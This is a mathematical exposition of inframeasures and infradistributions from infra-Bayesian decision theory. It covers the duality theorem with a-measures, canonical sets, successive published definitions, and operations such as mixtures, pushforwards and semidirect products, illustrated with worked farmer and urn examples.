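Walley's axioms imply that ψ is concave, monotone and 1-Lipschitz and that ψ(0) = 0. An inframeasure keeps the first three properties and a weaker form of the fourth, and drops the other requirements. Its value need not double when all the stakes double, and it need not give the constant 10 the value 10. The requirement on constants is dropped because an agent may think it possible that none of the listed outcomes will happen. An agent that is certain to receive 10 should value its prospects at 10, but a utility function that equals 10 at every listed outcome doesn't give this agent that certainty.

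### The definition

Let X be a compact space of outcomes, and let the utility functions be the continuous functions from X to the real numbers. An inframeasure is an expectation functional ψ that meets four conditions:

1. ψ is concave, so ψ(tf + (1 − t)g) ≥ tψ(f) + (1 − t)ψ(g) for every t from 0 to 1.
2. ψ is monotone, so ψ(g) ≥ ψ(f) whenever g is at least as high as f at every outcome.
3. ψ is 1-Lipschitz, so ψ(f) and ψ(g) differ by at most d whenever f and g differ by at most d at every outcome.
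4. ψ is weakly normalised, so ψ(0) ≥ 0.

An infradistribution is an inframeasure with ψ(0) = 0 and ψ(1) = 1.

The expected value under a probability measure meets all of these conditions, and so does the lower expectation of any credal set. Conversely, a linear infradistribution is the expected value under a probability measure, by the Riesz theorem. The Lipschitz condition follows from the others for linear functionals, but it must be assumed separately for concave functionals in general.

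Given monotonicity, the third condition is equivalent to requiring that raising the utility of every outcome by c raises the value by at most c. The argument is the same as under Walley's axioms, where the value rises by exactly c.

### Hypotheses that settle part of the value

Suppose a farmer chooses a crop before a summer that will be either wet or dry. The pair (x, y) gives the harvest's value in a wet summer and in a dry one. Under one hypothesis, the two kinds of summer are equally likely, so the crop's expected value is 0.5x + 0.5y. Under another, a flood destroys the field in spring with probability 0.3, and the farmer then receives compensation worth 2. The probability of no flood and a wet summer is 0.4, and the probability of no flood and a dry summer is 0.3. The expected value is therefore 0.4x + 0.3y + 0.6, where 0.6 is the compensation times the probability of the flood.

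The flood hypothesis is an a-measure, short for affine measure. An a-measure is a pair (m, b) of a nonnegative measure m and a number b ≥ 0, and it gives f the value m(f) + b. Here m has a total mass of 0.7, the probability that there will be a harvest. The constant b = 0.6 is the part of the expected value that is the same for every crop.

A farmer who trusts neither hypothesis and plans for the worse one uses the functional

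ψ(x, y) = min(0.5x + 0.5y, 0.4x + 0.3y + 0.6).

Suppose one crop is worth (4, 0) and another (0, 5).

| Crop | No flood | Flood hypothesis without compensation | Flood hypothesis with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| (0, 5) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Without compensation, the lower values are 1.6 and 1.5, and the farmer plants the first crop. With compensation, they are 2.0 and 2.1, and she plants the second. If she were sure of the flood hypothesis, the compensation would not change her choice, because it adds 0.6 to both crops. It matters here because it changes which hypothesis is worse for the first crop. A set of measures without constants would lose this information.

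This functional is an infradistribution, since ψ(0, 0) = 0 and ψ(1, 1) = 1, but it violates Walley's axioms. The constant pair (10, 10) has the value 7.6 rather than 10, because the farmer gets only 2 if the field floods. Similarly, (4, 4) has the value 3.4, while (2, 2) has the value 2.

The farmer could avoid constants by listing the flood as a third outcome with a utility of 2. Both hypotheses would then be ordinary probability measures. An a-measure lets her leave out outcomes that her choice no longer affects while still counting their utility. An agent has to do the same when an observation rules some outcomes out.

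### The duality theorem

The farmer's ψ is the minimum of two expressions of the form m(f) + b. Every inframeasure can be written in a similar way, though it may require infinitely many a-measures. By the duality theorem, a functional ψ is an inframeasure if and only if there is a nonempty set Ψ of a-measures (m, b), each of total mass at most 1, such that ψ(f) is the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of m(f) + b over Ψ for every utility function f. The lower envelope theorem for credal sets is the special case in which every mass is 1 and every b is 0.

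For one direction, we need to show that ψ(f), the infimum of m(f) + b over the a-measures (m, b) in Ψ, satisfies the conditions. Each a-measure gives an affine functional, which means a linear one plus a constant. This functional is monotone because m is nonnegative. It is 1-Lipschitz because m has mass at most 1, so m(f) and m(g) differ by at most the largest gap between f and g. The infimum keeps both properties. For example, if f and g differ by at most d, then m(f) + b ≥ m(g) + b − d ≥ ψ(g) − d for every (m, b) in Ψ, so ψ(f) ≥ ψ(g) − d. For concavity, m(tf + (1 − t)g) + b equals the same mixture of m(f) + b and m(g) + b, so it is at least tψ(f) + (1 − t)ψ(g). The value ψ(0) is at least 0 because it is the infimum of the constants b, which are nonnegative. The infimum is finite because m(f) + b is never less than minus the largest absolute value of f.

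The proof of the other direction constructs the a-measures from a functional that meets the four conditions. If there is only one outcome, a utility function is a number t and the graph of ψ is a curve that bends downwards. Such a curve is the lower edge of all the straight lines that lie above it. The proof shows that this holds in general and that each line is an a-measure.

1. Take all pairs (g, r) with r ≤ ψ(g), which form the region on or below the graph of ψ. The region is convex because ψ is concave, and closed because a Lipschitz functional is continuous. For any f and any ε > 0, the point (f, ψ(f) + ε) lies outside it. By the geometric form of the Hahn–Banach theorem, some hyperplane strictly separates the point from the region. The hyperplane cannot be vertical, because (f, ψ(f)) is in the region directly below the point, and a vertical hyperplane would have both on the same side.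 It is therefore the graph of a continuous affine functional A, with A(g) ≥ ψ(g) for every g and A(f) ≤ ψ(f) + ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, ψ(f) is the infimum at f of the affine functionals above ψ.
2. Let b = A(0). Then A(g) − b is linear and continuous in g, so by the Riesz theorem it is integration against a signed measure m. Every affine functional above ψ therefore has the form m(g) + b.
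3. Suppose that m(g) < 0 for some g that is nowhere negative. Then m(sg) + b = s·m(g) + b falls without limit as s grows. But ψ(sg) ≥ ψ(0) by monotonicity, so A would eventually drop below ψ. Hence m is nonnegative.
4. Let λ be the total mass of m. At the constant −c, the functional A has the value b − λc, and the Lipschitz condition gives ψ(−c) ≥ ψ(0) − c. Since A is above ψ, (λ − 1)c ≤ b − ψ(0) for every c > 0. This is possible only if λ ≤ 1.
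5. By weak normalisation, b = A(0) ≥ ψ(0) ≥ 0.

If Ψ contains all the a-measures found in this way, the infimum is always a minimum. This is because measures of mass at most 1 on a compact space form a compact set, and for a given f, only a-measures with constants in a bounded range can give values close to the infimum. Each f therefore has a worst a-measure in Ψ, just as each of the farmer's crops had a worst case among the two hypotheses.

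### What each condition rules out

Each of the four conditions is necessary. For each one, there is a functional on a two-outcome space that meets the other three but cannot be represented by a-measures of mass at most 1.

| Condition that fails | Functional | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| concavity | max(x, y) | an infimum of affine functionals is always concave |
| monotonicity | 1 − x | the measure gives the first outcome the weight −1 |
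| Lipschitz constant 1 | 2x | the measure has mass 2 |
| weak normalisation | x − 1 | the constant is −1 |

The functional max(x, y) is the value of a bet to an agent that expects the best. It assigns 1 to both (1, 0) and (0, 1) but only 0.5 to their equal mixture, so this agent considers itself worse off when it hedges.

Any affine functional that lies above 1 − x everywhere must be 1 − x plus a constant, so it has the same negative weight. This is because the difference between the two is affine and never negative, and an affine functional on a whole vector space takes negative values unless it is constant. Monotonicity therefore has to be on the list, although Walley could leave it out because it followed from his axioms. Full normalisation doesn't make it redundant either. On a single outcome, min(t, 2 − t) is concave and 1-Lipschitz and maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, but it falls from 1 to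 0 as t rises from 1 to 2.

Weak normalisation is the least substantial of the four conditions. Without it, the theorem would hold in the same form with constants of any sign, and adding the same number to all of an agent's values doesn't change its choices. The condition sets the convention that utility starts at 0 and the constant is utility already secured.

The Lipschitz condition requires the masses to be bounded, and requires that bound to be 1. On a single outcome with utilities of at least 0, the square root √t is concave, monotone and fully normalised. It is the infimum of its tangents, but the tangent at t = 0.0001 has a slope of 50, and the slopes grow without limit closer to 0. The slope of a tangent is the mass of its a-measure, so representing √t requires measures of unbounded mass. If t may be any real number, the same is true of 1 − e^(−t), whose tangent has a slope of about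 20 at t = −3 and whose slopes grow without limit as t decreases.

The functional min(2t, 1) is generated by just two a-measures, one with mass 2 and constant 0, the other with mass 0 and constant 1. It is fully normalised, since it maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, but its Lipschitz constant is 2, so full normalisation doesn't cap the mass at 1. Halving the functional gives min(t, 1/2), which leads to the same choices and is 1-Lipschitz, but maps 1 to 1/2. This agent's preferences can therefore be represented with Lipschitz constant 1 or with full normalisation, but not both.

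We can naturally read a mass below 1 as the chance that one of the listed outcomes will happen. A mass of 2 is too large to be a probability, so it makes sense only as a way to give a hypothesis more weight.

### Canonical sets and minimal points

Different sets of a-measures can give the same functional. As with credal sets, the farmer could add a mixture of her two hypotheses without changing ψ. The mixture halfway between them, for example, has weights 0.45 and 0.4 and a constant of 0.3. She could also add a flood hypothesis with compensation of 3 instead of 2, which raises the constant to 0.9. This doesn't change ψ either, because the new hypothesis is better for every crop than one she already has.

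If two sets always give the same values, the agent's choices can't depend on which one it has. Appel and Kosoy wanted such sets to count as one hypothesis, so they used the largest as the standard representative. This canonical set of ψ consists of all the a-measures (m, b) with m(f) + b ≥ ψ(f) for every f, the same a-measures that the proof of the duality theorem produced. It contains every other set that represents ψ.

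A canonical set is convex and closed, and if it contains (m, b), it also contains (m, b + c) for every c > 0. Conversely, any nonempty set of a-measures of mass at most 1 with these properties is the canonical set of the functional it defines. Canonical sets and inframeasures therefore correspond one to one. The correspondence reverses order, since ψ₁ is at least ψ₂ everywhere exactly when the canonical set of ψ₁ lies inside that of ψ₂. Adding a-measures to a set can only lower the worst-case value or leave it unchanged.

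Closedness here refers to the weak topology, in which measures converge if the expected value of every continuous function converges. Point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on converge to a point mass at 1. They do not converge in total variation distance, which compares the probabilities of all events, because point masses at any two different points are equally far apart. Appel preferred the weak topology partly because of agents that learn over time. Two environments that behave alike for a billion steps and then diverge are close in the weak topology but may be as far apart as possible in total variation.

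For each measure m in the canonical set, there is a smallest constant that goes with it:

b(m) = sup over f of (ψ(f) − m(f)).

An a-measure with this constant is a minimal point of the set. The farmer's minimal points are her two hypotheses and their mixtures. If the flood hypothesis has weight s in a mixture, the constant is 0.6s. None of these constants can be lower. At (2, 2) both hypotheses have the value 2, so ψ and every mixture do too, and a lower constant would put the mixture below ψ. The minimal points determine ψ, because raising a constant only raises the a-measure's value and so cannot lower the infimum. For a lower expectation, the minimal points are the members of the credal set, each with constant 0.

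Up to signs, b(m) is the convex conjugate, or Legendre–Fenchel transform, of ψ. Appel and Kosoy therefore call the correspondence LF-duality, and later infra-Bayesian work calls it the fundamental theorem of inframeasures.

### Utilities between 0 and 1

The definition so far allows utility functions to take any real value. Appel and Kosoy originally restricted their values to the interval from 0 to 1, which suits an agent with a worst and a best possible outcome. This restriction makes more hypotheses irrelevant.

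If the farmer's harvests are worth between 0 and 1, the flood hypothesis with compensation of 2 is never the worse one, because the compensation exceeds the value of any harvest. Specifically, 0.4x + 0.3y + 0.6 is at least 0.5x + 0.5y whenever 0.1x + 0.2y ≤ 0.6, and 0.1x + 0.2y is at most 0.3 when x and y are at most 1. The farmer's functional therefore equals 0.5x + 0.5y on this range, although the two functionals differ when utilities can be any real number.

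The canonical set must now include the flood hypothesis as an irrelevant addition, although it doesn't come from raising the constant of the no-flood hypothesis. Going from the no-flood hypothesis to the flood hypothesis changes the weights by −0.1 and −0.2 and adds 0.6 to the constant. These changes form a pair of a signed measure and a number. Such a pair is an sa-measure (signed affine measure) if the number is at least as large as the total size of the negative weights, as it is here, because 0.6 is more than 0.3. Sa-measures are exactly the pairs that give every utility function between 0 and 1 a value of at least 0, because the lowest value comes from the function that is 1 where the weights are negative and 0 elsewhere.

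Adding an sa-measure to a hypothesis therefore never lowers its value for the permitted utility functions. For such utilities, Appel and Kosoy took the canonical set to be closed under these additions. A minimal point is then one that doesn't equal another member of the set plus a nonzero sa-measure. The canonical set contains signed measures, but its minimal points must be a-measures. Signed measures are still needed because, as the farmer's example shows, some irrelevant hypotheses are ordinary a-measures that can't be reached by adding a-measures alone, since adding an a-measure never lowers a weight. With real-valued utilities, signed measures aren't needed for this, because the only pairs that never give a negative value are the zero measure with a nonnegative constant.

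The proof of the duality theorem also needs a repair, because its third and fourth steps use utility functions with values far outside the interval. Extending ψ to all utility functions first is enough to fix this. For any real-valued f, let ψ′(f) be the supremum of ψ(g) − e(g, f) over all g with values between 0 and 1, where e(g, f) is the largest amount by which g exceeds f at any outcome, or 0 if it never does. This extension is also concave, monotone and 1-Lipschitz, and it agrees with ψ on the permitted functions. Applying the theorem to ψ′ then gives the a-measures for ψ. Other extensions may exist, as the farmer's case shows, but any of them would work.

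When utilities have a maximum of 1, the functional that always has the value 1 plays a special role. It meets all four conditions, so it is an inframeasure, and its a-measure is the zero measure with constant 1. It isn't an infradistribution, because it gives the constant 0 the value 1. No functional with values between 0 and 1 lies above it, so its canonical set is contained in all the others. It represents a contradiction and is roughly analogous to the empty set, which is contained in every set.

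A worst-case rule needs to give a contradiction the best possible value, which is 1. If a farmer adds this functional to her list of hypotheses, the minimum over the list stays the same, so her choice of crop does too. If she instead averages it with another inframeasure ψ, the result is (ψ(f) + 1)/2, which ranks all crops as ψ does. If the value were 0, the minimum would be 0 for every crop and she would have no reason to prefer any of them.

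For real-valued utilities, the always-1 functional is still an inframeasure, but the functionals that are always 2 or always 1,000 lie above it. Only the empty set of a-measures lies inside every canonical set, and its infimum is +∞ by the usual convention, so the corresponding functional is always +∞. Some later definitions also admit this functional as an inframeasure. It behaves like the always-1 functional when an agent takes a minimum, but not when the agent takes an average, because averaging ψ with +∞ gives +∞ for every f and leaves the agent with no preferences.

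Some later infra-Bayesian work uses losses instead of utilities. If the loss is L = 1 − f, the agent's expected loss is 1 − ψ(1 − L), the largest expected loss over the a-measures in Ψ. This upper expectation is convex because ψ is concave. The content is the same, but the constants change. For an a-measure with measure m of mass λ and constant b, the expected loss is m(L) + (1 − λ − b). If the farmer's compensation is 1, as much as the best harvest, then λ = 0.7 and b = 0.3, so the constant in the loss is 0. The functional that is always 1 for utilities becomes always 0 for losses.

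### The published definitions

The definition changed several times. In August 2020, Appel and Kosoy defined an inframeasure, for utilities between 0 and 1, as a nonempty, closed, convex set that is also closed under adding sa-measures. Its minimal points had to be a-measures, and the functional it defined had to be uniformly continuous. For an infradistribution, the functional also had to assign 0 to the constant function 0 and 1 to the constant function 1. Convexity, closedness and closure under adding sa-measures don't restrict the agent's beliefs. They only select the largest of the sets that define the same functional. The condition on minimal points corresponds to monotonicity of the functional.

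Uniform continuity means that for every tolerance ε there is a distance δ, the same for all utility functions, such that the functional's values at f and g differ by less than ε whenever f and g are closer than δ. This is weaker than any Lipschitz condition. When there is only one outcome, a utility function is a number t between 0 and 1, and the functional √t is uniformly continuous, so it counted as an infradistribution under the 2020 definition. Appel and Kosoy called an infradistribution bounded if the masses of its minimal points had an upper bound, and the masses for √t have none.

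The definition requires uniform continuity rather than a finite Lipschitz constant so that the space of infradistributions contains all uniform limits of Lipschitz functionals in it. For example, the functionals min(√t, nt), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, have Lipschitz constant n. They differ from √t by at most 1/(4n), so they converge uniformly to it, but √t has no finite Lipschitz constant. Fixing the constant at 1 would also have kept limits in the space, because a limit of 1-Lipschitz functionals is 1-Lipschitz.

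By 2021, the functional had become the main object. An inframeasure was now a concave, monotone functional on utility functions, with any finite Lipschitz constant and ψ(0) ≥ 0. The utility functions could take values between 0 and 1 or in any bounded range of real numbers. On a compact space, any nonempty set of a-measures whose masses have an upper bound defines such a functional. Appel found that working with functionals shortened proofs from pages to lines, although he still considered sets better for intuition. He had also spent a month trying to make some operations on infradistributions behave well for utilities between 0 and 1 before switching to real-valued ones. Real-valued utilities make normalisation more arbitrary. On a scale from 0 to 1, normalisation fixes the functional's values at the worst and best utility functions, but 0 and 1 are not special when utilities can be any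 real numbers.

Appel's later exercise sheet caps the Lipschitz constant at 1, as this report does. When an agent chains many inframeasures together, a cap of 1 still holds, whereas larger constants could multiply. On a single outcome with utilities between 0 and 1, the three versions classify the earlier examples as follows.

| Functional | 2020 | 2021 | Exercise sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| √t | infradistribution | neither | neither |
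| min(2t, 1) | infradistribution | infradistribution | neither |
| min(t, 1/2) | inframeasure | inframeasure | inframeasure |
| always 1 | inframeasure | inframeasure | inframeasure |

Under the versions with looser bounds, an agent can turn almost any inframeasure ψ into an infradistribution by subtracting ψ(0) from every value and dividing by ψ(1) − ψ(0). This rescaling turns min(t, 1/2) into min(2t, 1). If the bound's constant is 1, the result may not satisfy the definition, so the agent must either use a looser bound or not rescale its beliefs after evidence. Rescaling fails under every version if ψ(0) = ψ(1). For utilities between 0 and 1, monotonicity then forces ψ to give every utility function the same value, so the agent's actions don't affect that value.

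### Outcome spaces that are not compact

The duality theorem needs one more condition if the space of outcomes is not compact. Suppose the outcome is a natural number, and let ψ(f) be the limit inferior of f(1), f(2), f(3), …, the lowest value that f keeps coming close to however far along the sequence one goes. This functional is concave, monotone, 1-Lipschitz and fully normalised, but no set of a-measures represents it.

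To see why, let fₙ be the utility function that is 0 below n and 1 from n on. Its limit inferior is 1, so any a-measure (m, b) above ψ satisfies m(fₙ) + b ≥ 1 for every n. Since m has finite mass, m(fₙ) tends to 0 as n grows, so b ≥ 1. The infimum of these a-measures at the constant function 0 is therefore at least 1, although ψ(0) = 0. Intuitively, the functional places all its weight at infinity, which is not one of the outcomes.

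Appel overlooked such cases when he first extended the theorem beyond compact spaces, and later repaired it by adding a continuity condition. Roughly, if a family of utility functions decreases to f at every outcome, the values ψ assigns them must decrease to ψ(f). The limit inferior fails this condition because the functions fₙ decrease to 0 while their values stay at 1. On a compact space, continuous functions that decrease to a continuous limit converge uniformly, by Dini's theorem, so the condition follows from the Lipschitz property.

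His definition for general spaces adds a condition to the existence of a set of a-measures. If a bounded sequence of utility functions converges uniformly on every compact set of outcomes, their values must converge to the value of the limit. This excludes complete ignorance about a natural number, which gives each utility function its greatest lower bound over all numbers. Let gₙ be 1 up to n and 0 afterwards. These functions converge to the constant 1 uniformly on every finite set of numbers, but complete ignorance gives every gₙ the value 0 and the constant 1 the value 1. An agent may still be completely ignorant about a natural number below a billion. It may also be completely ignorant about an infinite sequence of bits, because the space of such sequences is compact, so the half-known sequence needs no extra condition.

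## Which parts of probability theory carry over

The expected value under a probability measure is a linear infradistribution, so every theorem about infradistributions also applies to probability measures. Many constructions in probability theory are formulas about expected values that still make sense when the functional is only concave. Appel and Kosoy generally kept the formula and then worked out what it does to sets of a-measures. A set Ψ of a-measures can be thought of as the options of an adversary who knows the utility function f and picks the a-measure that gives f the lowest value.

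### Mixing hypotheses

A Bayesian with a prior values f at the weighted average of the values that the hypotheses give it. If the hypotheses are inframeasures ψ₁, ψ₂, … with weights ζ₁, ζ₂, … that add up to 1, the same rule gives

ψ(f) = Σ ζᵢψᵢ(f).

This mixture is again an inframeasure, because each of the four conditions survives averaging:

1. It is concave, since ψ(tf + (1 − t)g) = Σ ζᵢψᵢ(tf + (1 − t)g) ≥ Σ ζᵢ(tψᵢ(f) + (1 − t)ψᵢ(g)) = tψ(f) + (1 − t)ψ(g).
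2. It is monotone, since g ≥ f everywhere implies ψᵢ(g) ≥ ψᵢ(f) for every i, and the weights are nonnegative.
3. It is 1-Lipschitz, since for f and g at distance d, the difference between ψ(f) and ψ(g) is at most Σ ζᵢd = d.
4. It is weakly normalised, since ψ(0) = Σ ζᵢψᵢ(0) ≥ 0.

If there are infinitely many hypotheses, the sum must also be finite. This always holds for infradistributions, because ψᵢ(f) can't exceed the largest absolute value of f. A mixture of infradistributions is also fully normalised.

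In terms of sets, the adversary picks one a-measure from each Ψᵢ, and the prior mixes them with weights he can't change. For example, suppose one hypothesis puts the probability of the first of two outcomes between 0.2 and 0.4, and another puts it between 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, the mixture is the lower expectation over the probabilities between 0.4 and 0.65.

The proof uses the cap of 1 on the Lipschitz constants. Under the looser 2021 definition, a mixture can fail to be an inframeasure. For example, on a single outcome with utility t between 0 and 1, let ψᵢ(t) = min(4ⁱt, 1) have weight 2⁻ⁱ for i = 1, 2, 3, …. At t = 4⁻ⁿ, the mixture equals 3·2⁻ⁿ − 2·4⁻ⁿ, which is roughly 3√t when t is small, so the mixture has no finite Lipschitz constant. Without the cap, the weighted average of the Lipschitz constants must be finite.

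### Pushforward and pullback

Let g be a continuous function that turns each outcome in X into an outcome in Y. A belief ψ about X then gives a belief about Y, the pushforward of ψ along g:

(g∗ψ)(f) = ψ(f∘g),

where f∘g gives the outcome x the utility f(g(x)). On sets, g moves the mass of each measure and leaves the constants alone.

Ellsberg's single urn, with 20 red balls and 40 that are black or white, has the functional ψ(r, k, w) = r/3 + (2/3)·min(k, w), where r, k and w are the utilities of red, black and white. If g reports only whether the ball is red, the pushforward is an ordinary probability measure, with probability 1/3 for red. If g reports only whether the ball is black, the agent still has Knightian uncertainty, because the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

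Pullback goes the other way. Given a belief φ about Y, it produces the least informative belief about X that fits:

(g*φ)(f) = φ(y ↦ the minimum of f(x) over all x with g(x) = y).

If an agent knows only that the ball is red with probability 1/3, the pullback is the functional of Ellsberg's urn. A single probability measure would have to divide the remaining 2/3 between black and white, and φ does not determine how. For an urn with 20 balls of each colour, pushing forward and then pulling back also gives the functional of Ellsberg's urn, because g discards the division between black and white.

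### Beliefs built in stages

A Markov kernel is a function that assigns a probability measure on Y to each x in X, such as a probability distribution of house sizes for each level of income. An infrakernel K assigns an inframeasure K(x) instead. Given a belief ψ about x, the semidirect product is a belief about the pair (x, y):

(ψ⋉K)(f) = ψ(x ↦ K(x)(y ↦ f(x, y))).

We compute the value of f(x, y) starting with the second stage. For each x, K(x) gives a value to f(x, y) as a function of y. These values form a utility function on X, and ψ gives the value of this function. The adversary chooses in the opposite order, first picking an a-measure from Ψ and then, for each x that may occur, one from the set of K(x).

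Suppose a farmer thinks that the probability of a wet summer is between 0.25 and 0.75. After a dry summer, the price of the crop is high or low with equal probability. After a wet summer, mould destroys the crop with probability 0.2, and insurance then pays 1. If the crop survives a wet summer, she has no idea what the price will be. If h and l are the values of the crop at a high and a low price, then

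K(dry)(h, l) = (h + l)/2 and K(wet)(h, l) = 0.8·min(h, l) + 0.2.

A crop with h = 4 and l = 2 is worth 3 after a dry summer and 1.8 after a wet one. The worst-case probability of a wet summer is 0.75, so the crop's value now is 0.75 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.1.

The corresponding a-measure gives weight 0.6 to a wet summer with a low price and 0.125 to a dry summer with each price. Its constant is 0.15, the probability of a wet summer times the expected insurance payment after a wet summer. In general, if the adversary picks (m, b) at the first stage and (mₓ, bₓ) after x, the pair (x, y) gets weight m(x)·mₓ(y), and the constant is b plus the sum of m(x)·bₓ over all x.

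An agent interested only in y can use the pushforward of ψ through K, which is (K∗ψ)(f) = ψ(x ↦ K(x)(f)). Mixing hypotheses is a special case, in which x is the index of the hypothesis and ψ is the prior. ψ can also be a lower expectation, so an agent may have Knightian uncertainty about its own prior. In the mixture example, the probability of the first outcome is between 0.2 and 0.4 under the first hypothesis and between 0.6 and 0.9 under the second. If the weight of the first hypothesis may be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet that pays 1 on the first outcome has the value 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32, compared with 0.4 for equal weights.

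Ignoring y should recover the original belief about x, as it does for probability measures. This holds for inframeasures if K(x)(c) = c for every constant c. The farmer's case fails this condition because a promise of 4 for a wet summer is worth only 1 if mould destroys the crop, which makes K(wet)(4) = 3.4.

### Joint beliefs that do not split

Every joint probability measure on well-behaved spaces splits into a measure for x and a Markov kernel for y given x. This is the disintegration theorem, which underlies the usual notion of conditional probability. The theorem does not hold for inframeasures.

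Suppose an agent knows that each of two coins is fair but knows nothing about how they are related. The coins might always land the same way or always land differently. The agent's credal set contains all the joint measures under which both coins are fair. The agent bets on the second coin, and the winning side may depend on how the first coin lands. A win pays 1.

| Winning side if the first coin lands heads | Winning side if the first coin lands tails | Value of the bet |
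|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 1/2 |
| tails | heads | 0 |
| heads | tails | 0 |
| tails | tails | 1/2 |

In the table, the better winning side after the first coin lands heads depends on the winning side after it lands tails. No semidirect product has this property, because the bet after heads affects the total only through the single number that K(heads) gives it, and a higher number never lowers the total. One of the two sides would therefore be at least as good after heads, whatever the winning side after tails. Appel later showed that every credal set has a canonical nearby inframeasure that does split.

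### Products depend on order

If K(x) is the same inframeasure φ for every x, the semidirect product becomes the direct product,

(ψ×φ)(f) = ψ(x ↦ φ(y ↦ f(x, y))).

We can average over x first or over y first with the same result for probability measures (Fubini's theorem), but the two orders can give different values for inframeasures.

Let x be the result of a fair coin toss, and let y be a bit about which the agent knows nothing. The agent receives 1 if x and y match.

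| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the coin comes first, the adversary sees the toss before he picks the bit, so he can always pick the bit that gives 0, and the value is 0. If the bit comes first, he must commit to it before the toss, so the average is 1/2 for either bit, and the value is 1/2. This is why tossing a coin helps Ingrid only if Omega can't predict the toss.

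The order can matter even if both quantities have the same credal set. Suppose x and y each have two possible values, and the probability of the first value is between 0.25 and 0.75 for both. Write the values of f in a table with a row for each value of x and a column for each value of y, so that the first row is 4, 0 and the second is 2, 2. If the adversary learns x before he picks the probabilities for y, the rows have worst-case expectations of 1 and 2, and the total is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25. If he learns y first, the columns have worst-case expectations of 2.5 and 0.5, and the total is 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.

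Two other products don't depend on order. For credal sets, the free product contains every joint measure whose marginals (the separate distributions of x and y) lie in the two given sets. It therefore allows any correlation, and the value in the example of the coin and the bit is 0. The independent product contains every joint measure whose conditional distributions, both of y given x and of x given y, lie in the two sets. The agent then learns nothing about the coin from the bit, and the value is 1/2.

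If f depends only on x, g depends only on y, and neither is ever negative, the independent product gives fg the value ψ(f)·φ(g), just as expectations of independent variables multiply in probability theory. The expected value of f given y is always at least ψ(f), and the expected value of g is at least φ(g), so the expected value of fg is at least ψ(f)·φ(g). Combining the worst measure for f with the worst for g, independently, gives exactly this value. The direct product obeys the same rule for credal sets, but the free product does not. For example, the free product gives a probability of 0 that two fair coins both land heads, where the rule would give 1/4.

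### Probabilities of events

The natural analogue of an event's probability is the value of a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs. For a probability measure, the values for an event and its complement add up to 1. In the half-known sequence, however, the bet that the first bit is 0 and the bet that it is 1 both have value 0, so their values add up to 0.

For an infradistribution with Lipschitz constant 1, the values of the two bets can add up to less than 1 but not to more than 1. An equal mixture of the bets is the constant 1/2, so by concavity the average of their values is at most ψ(1/2). Since ψ(0) = 0 and ψ is 1-Lipschitz, ψ(1/2) is at most 1/2.

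This bound fails without the cap on the Lipschitz constant. The functional min(x + y, 1) equals 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an event and its complement would both have probability 1. This functional is fully normalised and was an infradistribution under the 2020 and 2021 definitions.

An ordinary measure's probabilities determine all its expected values, but an infradistribution's do not. On two outcomes, compare the lower expectation for probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75 with

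ψ(x, y) = min((x + y)/2, 0.75x + 0.25, 0.75y + 0.25).

The lower expectation and ψ both give each single outcome probability 0.25, the empty event 0 and the whole space 1. For a bet of 0.5 on the first outcome, however, the lower expectation is 0.125, while ψ gives 0.25. The constants in ψ raise its value at small stakes. Event probabilities don't show this difference because they contain no information about stakes.

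Results that depend only on monotonicity still hold. Markov's inequality, for example, bounds the probability that a nonnegative quantity f reaches a positive level a. A bet that pays a when f is at least a, and nothing otherwise, never pays more than f, so its value is at most ψ(f). If ψ is positively homogeneous, dividing by a gives the usual bound, ψ(f)/a.

### Infinitely many stages

An agent with an unlimited future needs a belief about infinite sequences of outcomes. It can build one from a chain of infrakernels K₁, K₂, …, where Kₙ gives the belief about the next outcome after the first n. In ordinary probability, a chain of probability kernels always determines a unique measure on infinite sequences for the spaces used here. For inframeasures, Appel had to impose extra conditions.

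One problem is that Lipschitz constants multiply when stages are chained. If f and g differ by at most d, and every K(x) has Lipschitz constant λ, their values after the second stage differ by at most λd. The first stage then multiplies this bound by its own constant. If every stage has a constant of 1.1, the bound after 50 stages is 1.1⁵⁰d, or about 117d. A change of 0.01 in the utility function could then change its expected value by more than 1, and the bound grows without limit as the chain gets longer.

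Appel's conditions of 2021 guarantee that an infinite chain works. On compact spaces, there are three:

1. Each K(x) is 1-Lipschitz.
2. Constants do not decrease, so K(x)(c) ≥ c for every constant c.
3. For every continuous f, the value K(x)(f) is lower semicontinuous in x, which means that it may drop suddenly at a limit point but may not jump up there.

Spaces that are not compact need a further condition, which keeps the beliefs from moving too much weight off to infinity.

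To value a continuous utility function f on infinite sequences, let fₙ be the lowest utility still possible after the first n outcomes. Since fₙ depends only on those outcomes, the finite chain of n stages gives it a value vₙ. Adding a stage that fₙ ignores can't lower this value, because each stage values a constant at no less than the constant itself. Since fₙ₊₁ is at least fₙ, monotonicity gives vₙ₊₁ ≥ vₙ. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the sequence vₙ is also bounded by 1, so it has a limit, which is the value of f. Replacing the worst case with any other assumption about the remaining outcomes would give the same limit, because on a compact space the largest gap between f and fₙ tends to 0, and the finite chains are all 1-Lipschitz.

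In the half-known sequence, for example, the infrakernels express complete ignorance about each odd bit and certainty that each even bit is 0. Let f be the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n for which bit n is 0. The guaranteed value is 1/4 after two bits, 5/16 after four and 21/64 after six. These values converge to 1/3, which is the lower expectation of f over the set M.

The condition on constants rules out, for example, a process in which each stage carries a 10% risk of ruin, which has value 0, and the agent leaves ruin off its list of outcomes. Each stage then multiplies values by 0.9, so the constant 1 has a value of about 0.005 after 50 stages. In the limit every utility function has the value 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another.

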